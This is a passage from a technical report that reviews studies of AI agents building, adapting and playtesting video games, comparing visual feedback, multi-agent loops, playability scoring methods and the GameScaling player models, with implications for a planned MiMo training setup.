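| Bai and colleagues | Build a game from a long specification | Browser, any library | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 108 games | Code tests, recorded play, human votes | 64.7 out of 100 on code tests |
| Jiang and colleagues | Adapt an existing web game | The game's own | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 games with 145 tasks | Audit by a model, checked by hand | 94% of tasks correct |
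| Huang and colleagues | Build a game from a short prompt | Browser | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | 200 games | An agent plays and checks a list of criteria | 72.3% of criteria met |
| Chi and colleagues | Change an existing project | Godot | Eight, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 333 tasks | Code tests | 53.8% of tasks solved |

The last two studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their scores are out of date, but their comparisons between settings are still useful.

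### Showing the agent its own work

Chi and colleagues gave the agents small tasks, such as adding a walking animation or filling an empty 3D scene with water, lights and spheres. Each model did the tasks once with only basic instructions. In another run, each model also had a tool for taking screenshots of the Godot editor and instructions for recording video of the running game.

| Model | Basic instructions | With screenshots and video | Change |
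|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 52.0% | +10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | 34.8% | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1% | 53.8% | +3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 16.5% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9% | 39.0% | +2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.9% | 20.7% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 44.1% | −1.3 |

The average gain is about 3 points. With 333 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance could explain most of the smaller changes but is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's.

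GPT-5.4's median token count per task also rose from 188,000 to 865,000, and the cost from 16 to 52 cents, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work and not from the pictures. On the other hand, the agents in the first run could already run the game, and their instructions mentioned that they could use images and videos. The experiment therefore measures the value of better tools for looking, and an agent that couldn't look at all might have done worse.

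Three of the models were also tested with each tool separately, and all three did best with video alone. GPT-5.4 Mini gained 6.3 points from video but only 0.9 from screenshots. The screenshots showed the editor rather than the view from the game's camera, and they couldn't show movement. In the lighthouse game, a screenshot might show a good tower even if the player starts the game facing a wall.

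GPT-5.4 failed one task because it put a single line in the wrong place. The task was to finish a rain effect in which one object produced the rain and another the splashes. The agent had to connect them through a property called `sub_emitter`. GPT-5.4 set the right property to the right value, but under the rain's material instead of the rain object. The property has no meaning on a material, so the rain and the splashes stayed unconnected. Someone reading the file could easily miss this because the line itself is correct. A video of the rain should reveal the missing splashes, provided that the agent checks for them.

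Mistakes like this were common. Chi and colleagues had a model classify the failures of the four best configurations, and 63% involved an object that was missing or in the wrong place in the scene's structure. Another 17% involved the camera's position or framing. Many faults in a 3D scene may therefore start in the structure of the file, even if the agent first notices them in a picture.

Huang and colleagues found a larger effect with whole games. One agent wrote the game, and another played it with mouse and keyboard, without access to the code, and sent back a list of suggested fixes. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the games met 72.3% of the criteria that human experts had written for them. When the first agent instead checked its work by rereading the code, the games met 58.7%.

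The two studies seem to disagree about Kimi K2.5. It gained only 1.8 points from pictures in Godot, but scored 56.9% with the playtester, compared with 45.5% in OpenGame, an earlier system that builds and runs games without playing them. OpenGame differs in other ways too, so the playtester may not account for all 11.4 points. The studies' designs also differ, which could explain much of the gap between the two results. Chi and colleagues let the agent decide when to look and what to look for, while Huang and colleagues required a session of play after every version and turned the problems found into instructions. A weaker model may do better with a written instruction such as "the enemies should patrol but stand still" than with a picture of some enemies. The scoring also matters, because a playtester finds faults that appear during play, and Huang and colleagues scored the games by playing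 them.

Bai and colleagues report that the models whose games people preferred did more live testing. About 90% of the debugging commands from the two OpenAI models were full builds, integration tests or browser checks, while more than 60% of those from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were type checks and isolated unit tests, which never draw a frame. This fits the idea that looking at the running game helps, but the models that made the less popular games opened the browser more often. Browser checks made up 17% of debugging commands for Kimi K3 and 21% for GLM-5.3, compared with 8% and 11% for the OpenAI models. Multiplied by the average number of debugging commands, these shares give about 25 to 28 browser checks per game for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and 14 or 15 for the OpenAI models. The models also differ in many other ways, so their debugging habits may have had little to do with the votes.

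For MiMo, these results support inspecting the rendered output, preferably in the running game and after every version. The gain could range from nothing to about 14 percentage points. MiMo may make fewer visual mistakes than GPT-5.4, and so gain less, because its training included graders that checked rendered results. It might gain more if the same training improved its ability to detect mistakes. A large city also has many more places to inspect than a small scene in Godot.

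### One agent or several

A direct test would compare one agent given, say, 90 million tokens with three agents given 30 million each, all using the same model and tools. None of the four studies makes this comparison, so we can't tell from them whether several agents build better games than one agent with the same total budget.

Jiang and colleagues' system is the closest to Xiaomi's. In it, a Builder agent takes an existing web game and adds tasks, each with a starting situation, a measure of progress and a check for success. One task in a mining game, for example, is to deliver enough iron to buy a drill. Two other agents then try the tasks, one by playing from screenshots and the other by writing a program that plays. If the game seems to be at fault, they send a report to the Builder, which checks the recording before changing anything.

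The experiment compared this full loop with a version in which the Builder never received the reports. A task counted as correct if it ran the original game and measured progress and success properly. A correct task counted as solved if the playing program could complete it from two different random starts.

| Builder model | Setting | Incorrect | Correct but unsolved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
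| GPT-6.1 Terra | Generic agents, no special tools | 120 | 24 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No reports | 51 | 60 | 34 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Full loop | 40 | 59 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No reports | 9 | 74 | 62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Full loop | 9 | 54 | 82 |

With Terra as the Builder, the reports raised the number of correct tasks from 94 to 105 and the model cost per game from $17.70 to $21.30. With Sol, they did not change the number of correct tasks. The players seem to help a weaker builder more because it leaves more faults for them to find.

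The number of solved tasks rose with both models, but this matters less for a game meant for people. People can already see where the soldiers, flags or platforms are, but the playing program can't see the screen, so it often sent the Builder requests to make these positions readable as data.

In the puzzle game *There Is No Game*, the progress measure stuck at 0.9 after a letter O fell. The Builder's own tests had missed this, and all nine tasks were incorrect. After the player reported the problem, the Builder repaired the measure, and all nine tasks became correct and solvable. In *Dome Romantik*, a player reported that a list of upgrades ran off the bottom of the screen. After the repair, one more task was correct, but the number solved fell from four to none. The repair may have broken something that the playing program relied on, or the program may just have played worse that time.

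Both settings used the same Builder and players, so this experiment measures the effect of the reports more than the effect of the number of agents. The instructions and tools had a much larger effect than the reports. Two generic agents running Terra produced 25 correct tasks, while the specialised setup without reports produced 94.

Huang and colleagues also don't show whether a second agent helps. They didn't test a single agent that both writes and plays the game, so the gain may come from playing the game rather than from having a second agent. A single agent might overlook a fault because it remembers what the code was supposed to do, which would be a good reason to keep the roles separate. But their two-agent system cost about $17 per game with GPT-5.4, compared with $12 for OpenGame, and a single agent could spend the $5 difference on nearly half of another attempt.

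All the agents in *3D GameDev Arena* could use subagents, but those that divided the work more didn't consistently do better. GLM-5.3 split a typical game into 25 subtasks and had the lowest score on code tests, while the two OpenAI models split it into 17 to 19. Kimi K3 used only seven subtasks and took about two to two and a half times as long as the OpenAI models at the same output speed. Bai and colleagues suggest that smaller subtasks keep each agent's history short.

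Adding more parts doesn't necessarily improve a scene. Kimi K3's games contained on average 13 downloaded 3D models and 60 simple shapes, far more than the other games, but players rarely preferred Kimi K3's. Bai and colleagues point out that each downloaded model comes with its own scale and orientation, and the agent has to make them fit together. A system that divides the work among specialised agents, such as *AutoUE* (2026), still has to solve this problem. AutoUE works in Unreal Engine and has separate agents for finding 3D models, arranging scenes, writing gameplay code, making objects interactive and playtesting.

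The experiments therefore support using a separate playtester in MiMo's loop more strongly than using more builders, although parallel builders can still save time. A 20% increase in cost would add only about 76 cents to the illustrative $3.80 build. But the effect could be quite different for MiMo. Jiang and colleagues started with finished games, while MiMo also has to invent the game, which leaves more for a playtester to find. MiMo's training with subagents may also have made it better at dividing work than the models in these experiments.

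### Testing playability

Bai and colleagues test the rules of each game with scripts. Before seeing any of the games, an agent divides every requirement into small checks. For the lighthouse, "the key opens the door" might become two checks, that the door stays shut without the key and that it opens with it. If *k*ᵢ of the *m*ᵢ checks for requirement *i* pass, the score for *n* requirements is

(100/*n*) Σᵢ *k*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ.

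A game that passes one of the two checks gets half the credit for that requirement. Agents write the test code separately for each game, because one game may store the key as `hasKey` and another as an item in a list. The tests can read such values but not set them, so they have to reach each situation through the game's own operations.

For the visual side, an agent plays the game in a browser and records short bursts at important moments. Another model uses the recordings to judge how clearly the 3D scene shows what is happening, and whether the player can tell what an action did and what to do next. Finally, people play two games made for the same task and vote without knowing which model made which.

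| Model | Code tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

The last column is the expected percentage of wins against an average opponent. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra are practically tied on the code tests, but people strongly prefer Astra's games. The scores from the judge that watches the recordings reflect part of this difference, but they also put Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3, and the voters don't. Bai and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the recordings being short and silent, while the voters play a whole session. The gap may also be partly noise, since the two models won 27.4% and 30.6% of their actual comparisons.

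In one of GLM-5.3's games, a tutorial panel kept covering the runner and the nearest part of the track. A script can confirm that the runner jumps at the right time and loses when it hits an obstacle without detecting that the panel blocks the player's view. The judge detected the panel, and GLM-5.3's game clearly lost all eight of its comparisons, two against each of four reference games.

Side-by-side comparison seems important for judging games. When Bai and colleagues painted a game's scenery in one flat colour, a judge that rated one moment at a time mentioned the colour but gave the same mark as it had for the unpainted version. A judge that saw both versions together gave the painted one a lower mark. This supports Xiaomi's decision to compare attempts during training as well as scoring them by a rubric.

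The recordings have a serious weakness as a test of whether a player can finish a game, because in 63% of the recorded moments the agent used an adapter that could set the game's state directly. For example, the agent could record a beautiful view from a lighthouse lamp room that no player can unlock.

Huang and colleagues have a model play with only mouse and keyboard and decide whether each criterion is met. To check this judge, they asked people to play all 200 games and mark the same criteria. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 87.9% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (91.4%). Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

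κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. The figure between people was 0.68. This is good evidence for automatic playtesting, but only for fairly simple games written in HTML. In a separate test with 20 browser games, GPT-5.4 managed 64% of the levels in platform games within ten attempts, against 87% for people. It often got the timing of jumps wrong, and a 3D game with climbing or sword fights would probably cause more trouble.

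The model chosen as playtester also affects which faults get fixed. GPT-5.4 mostly reported broken functions and unresponsive controls, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance. A developer could use one model to test whether the game works and another to judge how it looks.

A third method is to write a script that plays the whole game. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) used it on small Roblox games that a coding agent had generated. The agent also wrote the script, called an expert, which could read hidden information such as enemy positions but had to act through keyboard and mouse. The expert had to win at least 95% of its test episodes, while players that stood still, held the forward key or pressed random keys had to fail nearly every time. The expert also had to do about as well in the real engine as in a simplified copy of the rules,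 and the recorded frames had to change and could not be blank.

In the lighthouse example, the scripted expert would catch a door that never opens, and the player that only walks forward would catch a game that anyone can win by accident. But an expert that reads the key's position from the program can pick up the key even if it's invisible. The check for blank frames wouldn't catch this either, because the rest of the beach would still be moving.

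One way to measure any of these testers is to give them games with known faults. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) provides 50 game levels that human reviewers verified before 19 to 27 defects were added to each. It uses the levels to test whether coding agents can repair games, but they could also show how many faults a playtester finds and how many it falsely reports.

### GameScaling as a possible tester

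In October 2026, AI researchers at the Chinese game company miHoYo and several universities released GameScaling, a family of models that play games. According to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026), the eight models have between 800 million and 27 billion parameters and build on Qwen3.5. Their input is the current and recent frames and their previous actions, and their output is a short sequence of key presses and mouse movements. The demonstrations include mining in Minecraft, fighting in Doom and solving escape rooms. Developers can use the models freely under the Apache 2.0 licence.

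In the experiments above, researchers used other AI players to test generated or adapted games. Two of these studies include GameScaling, but only to compare its scores with those of other players. Neither the researchers nor TechNode mention anyone using it to test generated games.

GameScaling's scores differ greatly between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues found that its 9-billion-parameter version completed 3.1% of the tasks in PlayerBench, a set of 287 tasks from 50 web games. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 39.0%, and people playing the games for the first time completed 51.8%. Liu and colleagues report that the same GameScaling model averaged 0.361 out of 1 on five 3D games in Unreal Engine, better than several much larger general models. The choice of games probably explains most of the difference. The 3D games resemble the worlds in GameScaling's demonstrations, while PlayerBench also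 includes card games, bowling and tower defence. Jiang and colleagues also had to adapt GameScaling's software to their games, which may have lowered its score.

Losses are better evidence of a fault in a game when the player is skilled. A player that wins a working game with probability *q* loses *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 39%, five straight losses would happen in about 8% of working games, so they would be a good reason to look for a fault. At GameScaling's 3.1%, they would happen in 85% of working games and be almost worthless as evidence. The real tasks vary in difficulty, and a player may fail some of them every time, so even the stronger model's failures are less informative than this suggests. In the Unreal games, GameScaling scored 0.78 at shooting monsters but only 0.08 on an obstacle course, so if it failed to climb the lighthouse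 stairs, the stairs could easily be fine.

Cost is another reason to combine methods. Jiang and colleagues paid $54.70 to have GPT-6.1 Sol play from screenshots for an hour. A program written by the same model cost $10.80 to produce and 13 cents an hour to run, so the program was cheaper overall after about 12 minutes of play.

MiMo's loop could therefore use scripts to repeat the same playthrough after every repair, and use the slower player, which looks at the screen, only for major versions. People would still have to decide whether the game is fun. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested MiMo as the player, so how well this would work is uncertain. The PlayerBench games also pause while a model that plays from screenshots chooses its next action. If a MiMo tester needed the same pauses, it could finish the lighthouse game without detecting that night falls too soon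 for a person to reach the lamp.
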